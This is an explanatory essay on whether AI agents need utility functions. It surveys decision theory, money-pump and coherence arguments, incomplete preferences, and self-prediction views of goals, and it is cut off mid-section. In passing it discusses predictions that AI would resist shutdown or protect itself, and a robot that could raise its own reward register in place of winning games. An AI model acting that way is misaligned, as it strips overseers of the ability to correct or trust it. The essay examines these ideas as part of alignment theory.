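# Do agents need a pre-set utility function? Goals from self-modelling and the utility-maximiser model of AI agency

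## What it means for an agent to have a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. People who study the risks of advanced AI borrowed the idea from economics. In their standard picture, a capable AI system is a *maximiser*, an agent that has a utility function and takes whichever action has the highest expected utility. Many predictions about dangerous AI came from this picture, including the prediction that a machine would resist shutdown.

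Some researchers start from prediction instead. In their account, a system can have goals because it predicts the world, including itself, and acts in ways that make some of its predictions about itself come true. This leaves open whether an agent needs a utility function at all, let alone one pre-set by its designer. The answer depends largely on what it means to "have" a utility function.

### The parts of an agent

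An agent repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions. Levine (2026) gives the usual formal version in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians. At each step the world is in some state, which the agent sees only through a partial, noisy observation. The agent then acts, and the world moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does after each possible history of observations and actions. A *world-model* is the agent's internal means of predicting which observations each state produces and how actions change the state. In Levine's example, a delivery drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even with a friendly goal, the drone can be unsafe if its world-model is wrong. If its map marks a highway as the customer's address, it will set the pizza down in traffic.

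The utility function is a further part. In Levine's version it takes a complete course of events, from the first step to the last, and returns a number. Write τ for such a course of events and u(τ) for its utility. Once the agent has settled on a policy π, its world-model gives each τ a probability, Q(τ), and the expected utility of the policy is the average of the utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

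EU(π) = Σ Q(τ) × u(τ)

The maximiser adopts the policy for which this sum is highest.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses fruit to illustrate the arithmetic in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay that did much to spread the model. Suppose Alice values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to take an apple from her and toss a fair coin, giving her one orange for heads or three plums for tails. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 to her and the apple is worth 1, so she should accept. In this case, she comes out ahead whichever way the coin lands. If tails instead wins her only one plum and the coin is loaded so that heads comes up only a quarter of the time, the gamble is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.875, so she should keep her apple.

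Alice's utilities are meaningful only for comparing the gaps between outcomes. For example, her gain from swapping an apple for an orange is twice her gain from swapping a plum for an apple. Doubling all her utilities, or adding a million to each, would not change her choices, which is why Yudkowsky says it is meaningless to ask how much utility a person has scored by the end of their life.

That is still a lot to ask of an agent, since the function has to score every outcome, including ones the agent has never thought about. The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that serious ambitions have this form. Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) gives the example of an architect with a great cathedral in mind. The architect may work towards that ideal without having a meaningful score for how far some other cathedral falls short of it, or a preference between two gambles on lesser cathedrals. A defender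 of utility functions can reply that the architect still makes choices, and that an observer could work out the missing scores from them. That may be true, but having a utility function that fits one's conduct is different from having one in one's head.

### Three senses of having one

An agent has a utility function in the most literal sense when a designer writes one into it and the agent consults it to make choices. This is a *pre-set* utility function. The agent uses a *learned* utility function in the same way, but acquires it through training or experience, and possibly nobody knows what it contains. Both are *explicit*, meaning that something inside the agent corresponds to the numbers the function assigns. An *as-if* utility function is part of an observer's description of the agent. It is a set of numbers that matches the agent's choices, whether or not anything inside the agent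 corresponds to them.

Reading an agent's source code can settle whether it has a pre-set utility function, while finding a learned one requires working out what the agent's internal parts do. Finding an as-if function requires only a record of the agent's choices. As AI Impacts points out in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), any history of behaviour fits a utility function that rates that history above every other. So an as-if function is informative only when it is simple enough to predict what the agent will do next.

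*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) describes two tic-tac-toe players that make the same moves but choose them differently. One reads the rules and searches through the possible continuations for the best move, while the other looks up its move in a giant table. Because they play identically, any as-if utility function that fits one also fits the other. If someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the searching player still plays perfectly, but the table player loses to almost anybody.

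A thermostat, a chess engine and a person are the usual examples of increasing agency, and the idea of a utility function applies differently to each. The thermostat holds one number, the target temperature, and a rule that turns on the heat when the reading drops below it. That number is not a utility function, because the device never uses it to compare outcomes. A simple thermostat also learns nothing. An observer can still describe it as preferring a room at 20 degrees. Levine's test of that description is to connect the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of the heater. Each drop in temperature then brings more cooling, so the room keeps getting colder. The thermostat acted as if it preferred 20 degrees only while it was connected to a heater.

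A conventional chess engine is close to a pure example of an agent with a pre-set utility function. Its programmers give it a rule that scores a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, and it searches for moves that lead to high scores. It can rarely search to the end of the game, so it also needs to estimate how promising an unfinished position is, and many engines use a trained neural network to do this. The estimate predicts how well the engine will do under the scoring rule it already has, so it adds no new preference and shouldn't be counted as a learned utility function. An observer can easily predict the engine's behaviour by assuming that it is trying to win, at least within chess.

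It is hardest to say whether people have utility functions. Nobody wrote one into them, and Shah holds that many humans are goal-directed although there is no goal "baked into the brain" from which they choose their actions. People also revise their goals, as Levine notes, which makes it hard to attribute any single learned function to them. But the as-if sense can fit a person well. Yudkowsky's example is Robert, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who cares only about how many lives it saves. If no price per life is consistent with Robert's spending, he could save more people by rearranging the same money. So if he already saves as many as he can, he chooses as if he had put a price on a life. Suppose he accepts every option costing less than $500,000 per life and refuses every option costing more than $600,000, with none available in between. Any price between those figures fits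 his behaviour. Robert may have no price in mind. He may even find the idea taboo, and simply rearrange the spending until he can see no way to save anyone else.

Even a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour well may not identify its goal, because behaviour depends on both goals and beliefs. An observer who sees the drone lower a pizza onto a highway cannot tell from that alone whether it has an ordinary goal and a bad map, or a good map and a very odd goal. Levine states the general result that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world-model and a goal.

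### How the model entered AI safety

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro introduced the maximiser model to the subject with two papers. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) argues that self-improving systems converge on an architecture from John von Neumann's work in microeconomics. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in February 2008) adds that such systems will eventually represent their goals as utility functions, and derives from this a list of "drives", such as self-protection, that almost all of them would share.

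Omohundro did not assume that anyone would pre-set the function. In a talk on the second paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he allowed that the first builders might leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm. One reason he gave for why the goals would not stay implicit is that inconsistent preferences can be exploited. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, and a rival can make money from anyone with preferences like that. By what Omohundro calls the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids such losses only if it behaves as though it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Markets and natural selection punish only the weaknesses that some competitor has already found. Omohundro argued that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would look for all of its weaknesses.

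His other reason is self-modification. A system that can foresee that its later versions will rewrite themselves has an incentive to state its present goals clearly, so that the rewriting serves them. Otherwise, a mutation or a malicious suggestion might lead an agent that loves books to burn them.

The exploitation argument, even if it succeeds completely, supports only an as-if utility function. Omohundro needs the argument from self-modification to reach an explicit one, and that argument applies only to agents that can rewrite themselves and that plan for what their successors will pursue. Yudkowsky's essay surveys the reasoning behind a family of results, of which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is the classic, and draws only the weaker conclusion that an agent which avoids needless losses "can be viewed as if" it had consistent utilities. Yudkowsky writes that the utility function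 is not a separate thing "written on a stone tablet". He adds that if a machine's mistakes are too subtle for humans to detect, it will look coherent to them, whatever is going on inside.

Developers now build agents mainly by reinforcement learning, which neither author's argument is about. In this method, a numerical signal called *reward* scores the agent's actions, and training adjusts the agent so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Reward is distinct from a utility function: trainers use reward to shape the agent, while a utility function, if the agent has one, describes what the agent pursues, including after training has ended and the signal has stopped. The two may coincide, though Levine warns that they often do not.

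A chess robot from Omohundro's talk illustrates the difference between the reward used in training and the goal a robot learns. The robot has a register that counts the games it has won. If its trainers reward it each time the register goes up, the trained robot might pursue victories, a high number in the register, or something that merely accompanied both, such as capturing queens. The reward is the same in each case, and the difference shows only when the robot gets a chance to change the register directly. Omohundro himself was concerned with how a pre-set function is worded. A robot whose function is to make the register as large as possible can give up chess and increment the number, which would achieve nothing if the function referred to games actually won in the world.

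### Self-models and the rival view

A world-model may or may not include the agent. A chess engine's model covers the board and the opponent's possible replies, but it doesn't need to represent the engine as a computer program with its own tendencies. A *self-model* is the part of a world-model that represents the agent's own abilities, dispositions and likely actions. A person uses her self-model when she judges that she cannot lift the piano or that she will probably skip the gym on Friday.

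The maximiser account also includes self-models, but as tools for pursuing goals that come from elsewhere. Omohundro expected almost every advanced system to model itself in detail, because a system that changes its own code should understand that code first.

According to the rival view, an agent's goals come from its model of itself. A system that predicts the world well will also predict its own behaviour, and some of these predictions come true because the system makes them. For example, when it expects its arm to move, that expectation causes the movement. Its goals are the outcomes it expects its own actions to bring about. They depend on what kind of agent it takes itself to be, and no separate function scores the alternatives.

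Ngo's *Agents as webs of beliefs* sketches this view, and *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026), an essay written under Ngo's mentorship, applies it to large language models. In the essay's example, "I will be hydrated" counts as a goal because the speaker expects it and it depends on the speaker reaching for a glass of water, while "The sun will rise" does not count because it will happen whatever the speaker does. The view appeals to Ngo partly because it makes sense of procrastination. An agent that took the action with the highest expected utility would act as soon as it had identified that action. People often know what would be best and fail to do it, which Ngo explains by saying that they do not fully expect it of themselves. Ngo says the proposal is still informal, and a defender of the utility-maximiser model could attribute procrastination to ordinary error or competing desires.

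### Three questions in one

"Do agents need a utility function?" can now mean three things. The first is whether an agent must contain a utility function to be goal-directed, that is, to act to bring about some state of the world and adjust when obstacles appear. The second is whether capable agents will come to behave as if they had one. The third is whether the danger people fear from maximisers depends on agents containing a utility function or behaving as if they did.

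An agent can behave as if it maximises a utility function without containing one. If Shah is right about human beings, they are already a counterexample to the claim that a goal-directed agent must contain a utility function. That would not affect Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns only how capable agents behave. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, which takes the opposing view, accepts that self-predicting systems with enough computing power might become consistent enough to approximate utility maximisation. The two views therefore differ most on what is inside an agent and where its goals come from.

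Whether a system is dangerous is a separate question from whether it has a utility function. People who worry that an AI system would stop them from switching it off are predicting its behaviour in a situation it has not met before. Shah argues that such a prediction assumes the system will carry a goal over into new circumstances. The tic-tac-toe table carries no goal over, even though it fits a utility function perfectly, while a person may pursue a goal through every obstacle for decades without having a utility function in their head.

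## What theorems about rational preference prove

Omohundro and Yudkowsky both used theorems from economics to argue that capable agents will behave as if they had utility functions. Nobody disputes the theorems, which relate a description of an agent's preferences to a numerical one. But they apply only if the preferences satisfy certain axioms, so an argument about AI also needs a reason to expect a capable system to satisfy them. The usual reason is that an agent that violates the axioms will sooner or later needlessly lose something it values.

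### Reading a utility function off choices

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known of these theorems in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A 30% chance of a car and a 70% chance of nothing is a lottery, and so is a car for certain. An agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M when it considers L at least as good. If it also weakly prefers M to L, it is indifferent between them. If it does not, it strictly prefers L. The theorem has four axioms:

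- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one of them to the other.
- Transitivity: if it weakly prefers L to M and M to N, it weakly prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if it strictly prefers L to M and M to N, then some gamble between L and N is better than M in its eyes, and some other gamble between L and N is worse.
- Independence: if it strictly prefers L to M, it also strictly prefers a gamble between L and N to the same gamble with M in place of L.

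In Levine's statement of the theorem, any preferences that satisfy these axioms have a matching function u from outcomes to numbers. The agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when

Σ L(ω) × u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) × u(ω)

where L(ω) is the probability that lottery L gives to outcome ω. The converse also holds, so no such function exists for an agent that breaks even one of the axioms.

An example with three outcomes shows where the numbers come from. Dana would rather spend a week in Lisbon than a week in Leeds, and a week in Leeds than a week at home. We can set u(Lisbon) = 1 and u(home) = 0, which is only a choice of scale. To find u(Leeds), we offer Dana either Leeds for certain or a ticket that gives Lisbon with probability p and home otherwise. Dana takes the ticket when p is 0.95, takes Leeds when p is 0.3, and is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 0.7, then u(Leeds) = 0.7.

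We can use that number to predict choices Dana has not yet made. Suppose ticket X gives a 50% chance of Leeds and otherwise home, while ticket Y gives a 40% chance of Lisbon and otherwise home. Since Dana is indifferent between Leeds and a 70% chance of Lisbon, we can replace Leeds with that chance inside ticket X. Ticket X is then as good as a 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% chance of Lisbon, so Dana will choose Y. This prediction uses all four axioms. Completeness means Dana has an answer to every question, continuity ensures there is a switching point, independence allows the replacement, and transitivity lets us combine the steps.

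This procedure starts with preferences and constructs the utility function from them. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, until the early 20th century people widely took utility to be a psychological quantity, often the balance of pleasure over pain. Someone who held that view could explain a choice by its utility. On what Easwaran, in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, calls the orthodox view, preference is the fundamental concept. Y has more utility because Dana would pick it, so the utility does not explain the choice. On this view, the theorems give no reason to think that Dana's head contains the number 0.7. Easwaran explores an alternative that does not start from these theorems.

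### Probabilities without dice, values without worlds

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they would be for a roulette wheel. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dropped this assumption. In his theorem, an agent has preferences between *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every state the world might be in. If those preferences satisfy a longer list of axioms than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, an observer can construct both a utility function and a set of probabilities from the preferences. Roughly, an agent that would rather win $100 if it rains than if it snows counts as thinking rain more likely.

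Some reasonable-looking preferences do not fit Savage's method. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, describe two urns of red and black balls. Half the balls in one urn are red, and the mix in the other is unknown. Some people would rather hold a $100 ticket on red from the known urn than one on either colour from the unknown urn. Savage's method would have to assign red and black in the unknown urn probabilities that are each below one half, which is impossible because the two must add up to one.

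Both theorems still assume a fixed set of outcomes for the utility function to score. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argues against "reductive utility", a common view of what those outcomes are. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, its utility function gives each configuration a number, and a computer could calculate that number to any desired accuracy. If such an agent cared about beauty, its utility function would have to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

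Demski's counterexample to the computability requirement is a simple utility function that gives 10 if the agent ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. To score a whole world, a program would have to check the days one by one for a press. In a world without a press, the search never ends, so no program can compute the function.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a framework in which the difficulty does not arise. It attaches value to *events*, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I press the button", and does not require that there be any complete worlds at all. The values have to fit together as averages. For two events A and B that cannot both happen,

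U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

An agent facing the button can then value its situation using only q, its probability that it will ever press. The value is 10q − 10(1 − q), or 20q − 10. Suppose the agent initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to never pressing, 0.4 to pressing on the first day, 0.2 to the second, 0.1 to the third and so on. At first q is 0.8 and the situation is worth 6. After one idle day q falls to two thirds and the value to about 3.3. After two idle days the value is 0, and after three it is about −3.3. The agent never has to search through an endless world to find these values. As Demski notes, it would in fact press the button at once.

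The Jeffrey–Bolker framework partly answers Ngo's complaint that a utility function has to score things the agent has never considered. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions even approximately, and easier to believe that "humans have expectations on propositions". But the framework still assigns numbers to events, and its theorem still starts from axioms about preference. In a critical review published with the essay, the reviewer adds that the framework leaves out how an agent forms its propositions and how observations should change their values. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs utility functions that a computer cannot calculate.

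Demski would go further and drop the utility function, keeping only the requirement that nobody can too easily exploit the agent's expectations through a series of bets. An agent could meet this requirement and still procrastinate forever when delay brings some benefit, because it could keep expecting to act later. Demski considers this a problem for anyone building such a system. It also means that an agent's expectations about itself can be consistent without being accurate.

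### Losing money in a circle

The claim that matters for AI is stronger than the theorems so far, none of which involves a loss. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* claims that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent ordering must be following a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

The standard evidence for this is the *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than when it started. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a job candidate prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. The candidate holds A. For $20 the dean will exchange it for C, which the candidate prefers. For another $20 the dean will exchange C for B, and for a third $20, B for A. The candidate then holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer the same trades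 again.

A candidate who can see what is coming may do better. Suppose the candidate knows the dean will make exactly three offers, and plans backward from the last one. A candidate holding B at that point would pay for A, so accepting B at the second offer means ending up with A, having spent $60. Refusing B means keeping C, having spent $20. The candidate prefers C to A and would rather spend less, so they would refuse B. Knowing this, they accept the first offer and stop there, with a contract they like better than the one they started with. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, calls this the foresight response and constructs a modified pump to get around it. Foresight also offers less protection against a dean who keeps repeating the offer after a refusal.

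How much money pumps prove depends on what the agent knows, how it plans and what the exploiter can do. *On money pumps* formally defines what it means to be invulnerable to pumps and to take every opportunity for gain, and shows that behaviour can meet both standards while satisfying none of the usual consistency assumptions. Deriving an ordering of the options requires two more conditions.

The most recent money pumps are meant to work with weaker assumptions. Elga and Gustafsson aim theirs at people who avoid the unknown urn. Their example is an agent that would rather bet $100 on a coin landing heads than on alien life existing, and would rather bet on tails than on there being no aliens. The agent is about to learn whether the two answers "match", meaning either heads and aliens or tails and no aliens. If they match, the bets on heads and on aliens pay out in exactly the same cases,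 so the agent no longer prefers either. The same goes for the bets on tails and on no aliens.

If the questions do not match, heads pays whenever "no aliens" does, and tails pays whenever "aliens" does. If the agent no longer strictly prefers heads to "aliens" at this point, its original preference for heads over "aliens" will disappear or reverse whatever it learns. If it still has that preference, it must also strictly prefer "no aliens" to tails, because those bets now have the same payoffs as heads and "aliens" respectively. Its original preference for tails over "no aliens" will then disappear or reverse whatever it learns. Either way, the agent knows in advance that it will abandon one of its preferences. Elga and Gustafsson argue that such an agent will give something up and get nothing in return, even though it could have kept it for free.

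The argument is short and makes few assumptions about the agent, but one of them is completeness. An agent that doesn't prefer heads to aliens might not prefer aliens to heads or be indifferent between them either, and then the reversal would not follow. Elga and Gustafsson refer readers to Gustafsson's separate arguments about such agents. Much therefore depends on whether a money pump can show that rational preferences must be complete.

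### Options an agent cannot compare

The economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026), which cites his remark, is one of several papers that drop the axiom and keep most of the others. The result is a family of utility functions instead of a single one, so only some comparisons have a definite answer.

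An agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always chooses something when it has to. The philosopher Elliott Thornley explains why in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Someone who is indifferent between two jars that each contain ten dollar bills will prefer whichever jar gets one more bill. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. This person is not indifferent, because any improvement to the egg would then make them prefer it. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out.

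An agent with gaps in its preferences can also be money-pumped. Let A be the egg with $20, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus and cannot compare B with either of them. Suppose it starts with A and someone offers B in exchange. Since the agent doesn't prefer A to B, it may accept. The person then offers A-minus for B, and again it may accept. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the egg but without the $20.

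The word "may" matters because the agent with the egg could have turned down either trade without going against any preference, whereas the candidate with the three contracts preferred every trade the dean offered. Thornley suggests a rule that would protect the agent, which is never to take an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, the agent would refuse A-minus and keep the album. It would have lost nothing by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer anything it gave up to the album.

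Thornley argues that the rule can never force the agent to act against its own preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can plan backwards from the last one. Such a planner moves on to a second choice only if at least one option there is no worse than anything it is giving up. Suppose that at the second choice the rule made it choose C although it strictly preferred D. The rule excludes D only if D is worse than some option the agent has turned down. Since C is worse than D, C is also worse than that option, so the rule excludes both. But at least one option had to be left, so this can't happen.

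Thornley's title refers to theorems stating that an agent either looks like an expected utility maximiser or is liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley went through the results that people usually cite and found none that fits this description. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey do not mention dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" theorems involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and independence also assume completeness. On Thornley's reading, Omohundro's derivation overlooks completeness.

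Commenters objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Yudkowsky had used the term loosely for any result on which an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has some kind of consistency, and they said the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem surely counts. Thornley replied that, whichever behaviour and consistency are specified, either the theorem doesn't exist or it doesn't support the conclusion about AI. The commenters have a fair point about the label, but it doesn't restore the argument from losses to utility maximisation, which still needs a reason to assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

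Gustafsson offers a stronger money pump, which relies on a principle of caution: an agent should avoid any situation in which it could make itself worse off but not better off. Critics reply that an agent has no need to avoid such a situation if it can choose sensibly once there. This seems right if the agent can trust itself to follow a rule, but the principle has more force otherwise.

### Whether the gaps would last

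An agent that follows Thornley's rule might still end up behaving as if it had complete preferences, because each time it turns down an option, the rule forbids some later ones. Sami Petersen, who develops a formal version of the rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), calls this the trammelling concern.

Petersen's agent looks at whole plans. At each point it considers the plans that are acceptable by its preferences, and discards any that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. Petersen distinguishes an *exploitable* agent, whose preferences compel it to accept a sure loss, from one that merely permits itself such a loss, as the agent with the egg does. Even a short-sighted agent avoids compelled losses, as long as it has no cycle of preferences that includes a strict preference. To rule out permitted losses as well, the agent needs to plan ahead. Reasoning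 backwards and striking out inferior options isn't enough by itself, but it is enough when combined with Petersen's rule. The result holds under uncertainty, even when an event's probability depends on how the agent intends to respond to it.

On trammelling, Petersen gives the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay to water, since it might set off towards the water tomorrow. Petersen also considers agents that meet options they had never thought of. The rule fills gaps in these agents' preferences only if new options turn up, and the number of mutually incomparable options puts a permanent upper limit on how much it fills.

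John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, disagreed in a long exchange below Petersen's post. He pointed out that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves just like an agent with complete preferences that favour that plan. People who hope to use preference gaps to build a machine that accepts being switched off care about what the machine does, not which plans it might have picked at the start. Petersen replied that a description with complete preferences would make wrong predictions. For example, an agent that prefers A-plus to A, but cannot compare either with B, will take A-plus or B when offered all three. An observer might model this as indifference between A-plus and B. If the agent is then offered A-plus, B and an improved B-plus, it should certainly take B-plus according to the observer's model, but it may still take A-plus.

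*Why not subagents* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. For example, two people might share a pizza, and each can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one likes anchovy least and the other likes it most. They have mushroom, and someone offers anchovy, which they could later swap for pepperoni. If each person vetoes whatever looks worse at the moment, they are stuck with mushroom. They can do better by agreeing in advance to accept certain swaps with certain probabilities, which makes them more likely to end up with pepperoni and less likely to end up with mushroom.

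Thornley replies that the short-sighted veto causes the trouble. A pair that looked ahead would accept anchovy when they knew pepperoni was coming, without any commitment. A short-sighted agent would need something else, such as a designer or a training process, to complete its preferences, and that wouldn't always help. Suppose the agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. Half the time, choosing B would have led to an offer of A-plus, so choosing A was a mistake. The other half, choosing A would have led to an offer of B-plus, so choosing B was a mistake. The chance of a mistake is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. A commitment reduces that chance only if one kind of opportunity is more common than the other.

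Wentworth objected that agents rarely know which trades they will meet, and that small decision trees make Thornley's rule look better than it would in a rich environment. Thornley answered that an agent can treat a possible future trade as part of a lottery and apply the rule to the lottery. But Thornley conceded that while an agent normally has a reason to keep a preference, because losing it would lead to choices the agent now thinks worse, it may have no such reason to keep a gap in its preferences.

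Petersen's results refute the claim that an agent with incomplete preferences must lose, but they leave open whether a trained system would have gaps in its preferences, or keep them. Training might remove the gaps for a reason unrelated to exploitation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the data developers use to align AI systems generally come from people who had to pick one of two answers and could not say that the answers were incomparable. A system trained on such data might appear to have complete preferences simply because nobody recorded a gap.

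### A theorem with no trades in it

Wentworth and Lorell also offered a theorem that doesn't use money pumps, in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). In its setting, the agent chooses an action at each step, and that action and the world's current state determine the next state. Nothing is hidden from the agent, and only the state at some final time T has value.

The theorem identifies policies that are optimal only in the trivial case where every final state is worth the same. For example, a robot can move between any two of three rooms at every step, but its policy is to stay where it is. If the kitchen is the best place to be at time T, a robot in the garage should go there, but it doesn't. The same reasoning applies to each room, so staying put is optimal only if all three rooms are equally good.

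The general proof works backwards from the end. Given the values of the final states, the value of being in state S at an earlier time t is that of the best state the agent can reach next:

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), over every S′ reachable from S

An optimal policy always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. Suppose an agent can move to either X or Y from each of two states, and its policy goes to X from one and to Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, X must be worth at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as X, so they are equal. The final states that the policy reaches from X and from Y must then be equal in value too. If inconsistencies like this link all the final states, the policy is optimal only when every final state has the same value. Otherwise, there is always a way to assign final states values that are not all equal and for which the policy is optimal.

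Wentworth and Lorell use the result to answer the objection that any behaviour fits some utility function. The objection holds if the function can reward each step, but if only the final state counts, many policies fit only trivial functions. They expect this to carry over to agents that work towards distant goals, and note that an approximate version of the result covers agents that are only nearly optimal.

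The theorem has a narrow scope, as the post presenting it states. The proof fails when the agent is unsure what state it is in, which excludes Levine's delivery drone and nearly every real system. A commenter on the post objected that the theorem assumes an agent trying to get the best final outcome, and that nobody has shown a superintelligence would be one. The commenter also accused defenders of coherence arguments of conflating the easily accepted claim that an observer can represent an agent as a maximiser with the harder-to-accept claim that it works like one inside.

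The robot that stays put behaves exactly like an agent that cannot compare the three rooms and keeps what it has when in doubt. The theorem correctly implies that no interesting utility function over final states describes such an agent. But the agent never ends up in a room it considers worse than another it could have reached, so it is hard to see what it has lost.

### Would a capable system avoid exploitation?

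Even if every violation of the axioms left an agent open to a money pump, that would not show that advanced AI will obey them, because a system can be exploitable in theory and still do well in practice. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales divides the argument into three premises and rejects them all: that agents who violate the axioms are exploitable, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, and that it would be informative to learn that an AI acts as if it maximised expected utility.

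On the first premise, Bales concedes more than Thornley, allowing that there are exploitation arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds none for continuity. An agent violates continuity if it will not accept any risk of disaster, however small, for a modest gain. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of the disaster, and would also pay a penny to remove a 0.01% risk or a far smaller one. Each penny buys a lower risk of disaster, so the agent does not suffer a guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish. An AI that gave infinite weight to avoiding some catastrophe would behave like this.

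The second premise assumes that developers and competition will put strong pressure on AI systems to be competent. Levine similarly argues that selection may, over time, favour agents that are well described as maximising something. Bales accepts that some such pressure exists but doubts that it is strong enough to make agents satisfy the axioms fully. Companies face ruthless competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice prefers X to Y to Z, Bob prefers Z to X to Y, and Carol prefers Y to Z to X, the board will vote for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Gustafsson's job candidate has the same preferences, and boards like this survive. There is also some evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because people represent the world in finer detail and so have more preferences to keep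 consistent.

Bales then considers whether being unexploitable is worth the effort. It helps a system only if someone is able and willing to run the money pump, which would require knowing the system's preferences and having the right goods to trade. People who take advantage of others mostly use better information, economic power or threats, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against any of these. The effort of making preferences consistent could be spent on something more useful, such as understanding the stock market.

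Choosing by expected utility over a detailed model of the world is also computationally intractable, and an agent that merely behaved as if it did so in every case would have to solve the same problem another way. Levine likewise considers the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture. An agent can use a coarser model or an approximation, but it will then satisfy the axioms only approximately.

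A system with cyclic preferences has a reason to leave them alone, which counts against Omohundro's argument that self-modifying systems will make their own goals consistent. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor with consistent preferences. The successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If, for example, it prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to replace C with A, which the original system considers a change for the worse.

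Bales thinks the third premise fails because any behaviour fits some utility function. To make predictions, one has to say in advance what kind of utility function the system is likely to have, and the theorem does not provide that knowledge. Bales would keep the weaker claim that pressure for competence may push AI systems towards approximating expected utility maximisers, especially in situations they meet often and in those where someone is likely to exploit them. This claim is plausible but far from proven. It would allow for a system that bargains very hard in its daily business but has no consistent preferences about anything else.

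### Applying the theorems to a physical system

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using these theorems to test AI models, without anyone having to decide what the right answers are. One test uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about purchases. Suppose apples cost $1 and oranges $2 on Monday, and a system with $10 to spend buys two apples and four oranges. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it spends $10 on four apples and two oranges. On each day it could have bought the other day's basket for $8. No utility function on which more fruit is always better can account for both purchases. The paper uses other theorems to test whether a model's probabilities are consistent, and whether its investments fit any single combination of beliefs and preferences.

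Failing a test of this sort rules out every utility function of the specified kind. Passing shows less, because the test covers only observed choices. The axioms apply to every possible pair of lotteries, and no experiment can check infinitely many pairs. The result also depends on how the tester defines an outcome. For example, the system with the fruit would pass if its utility function could depend on the day of the week.

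We can't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference using a record of forced choices, so gaps need a separate test. Thornley's example of the extra dollar suggests one. If a system will swap the egg for the album, we can then offer it the egg plus a dollar in exchange for the album. An indifferent system will accept. A system that refuses either has a preferential gap or has changed its preferences since the first swap.

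All of these tests concern only whether an agent chooses as if it had a utility function. Dana's u(Leeds) would be 0.7 whether Dana made the same choices by calculating on paper, following a vague feeling about the weather or ringing a friend each time.

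## Why behaviour that fits a utility function may have no goal behind it

Shah showed how to write a utility function that fits any agent's behaviour, even if nobody would say the agent has a goal.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

Take any policy, and let τ again stand for a complete course of events. Then define

u(τ) = 1 if every action in τ is the one the policy would take at that point, and 0 otherwise.

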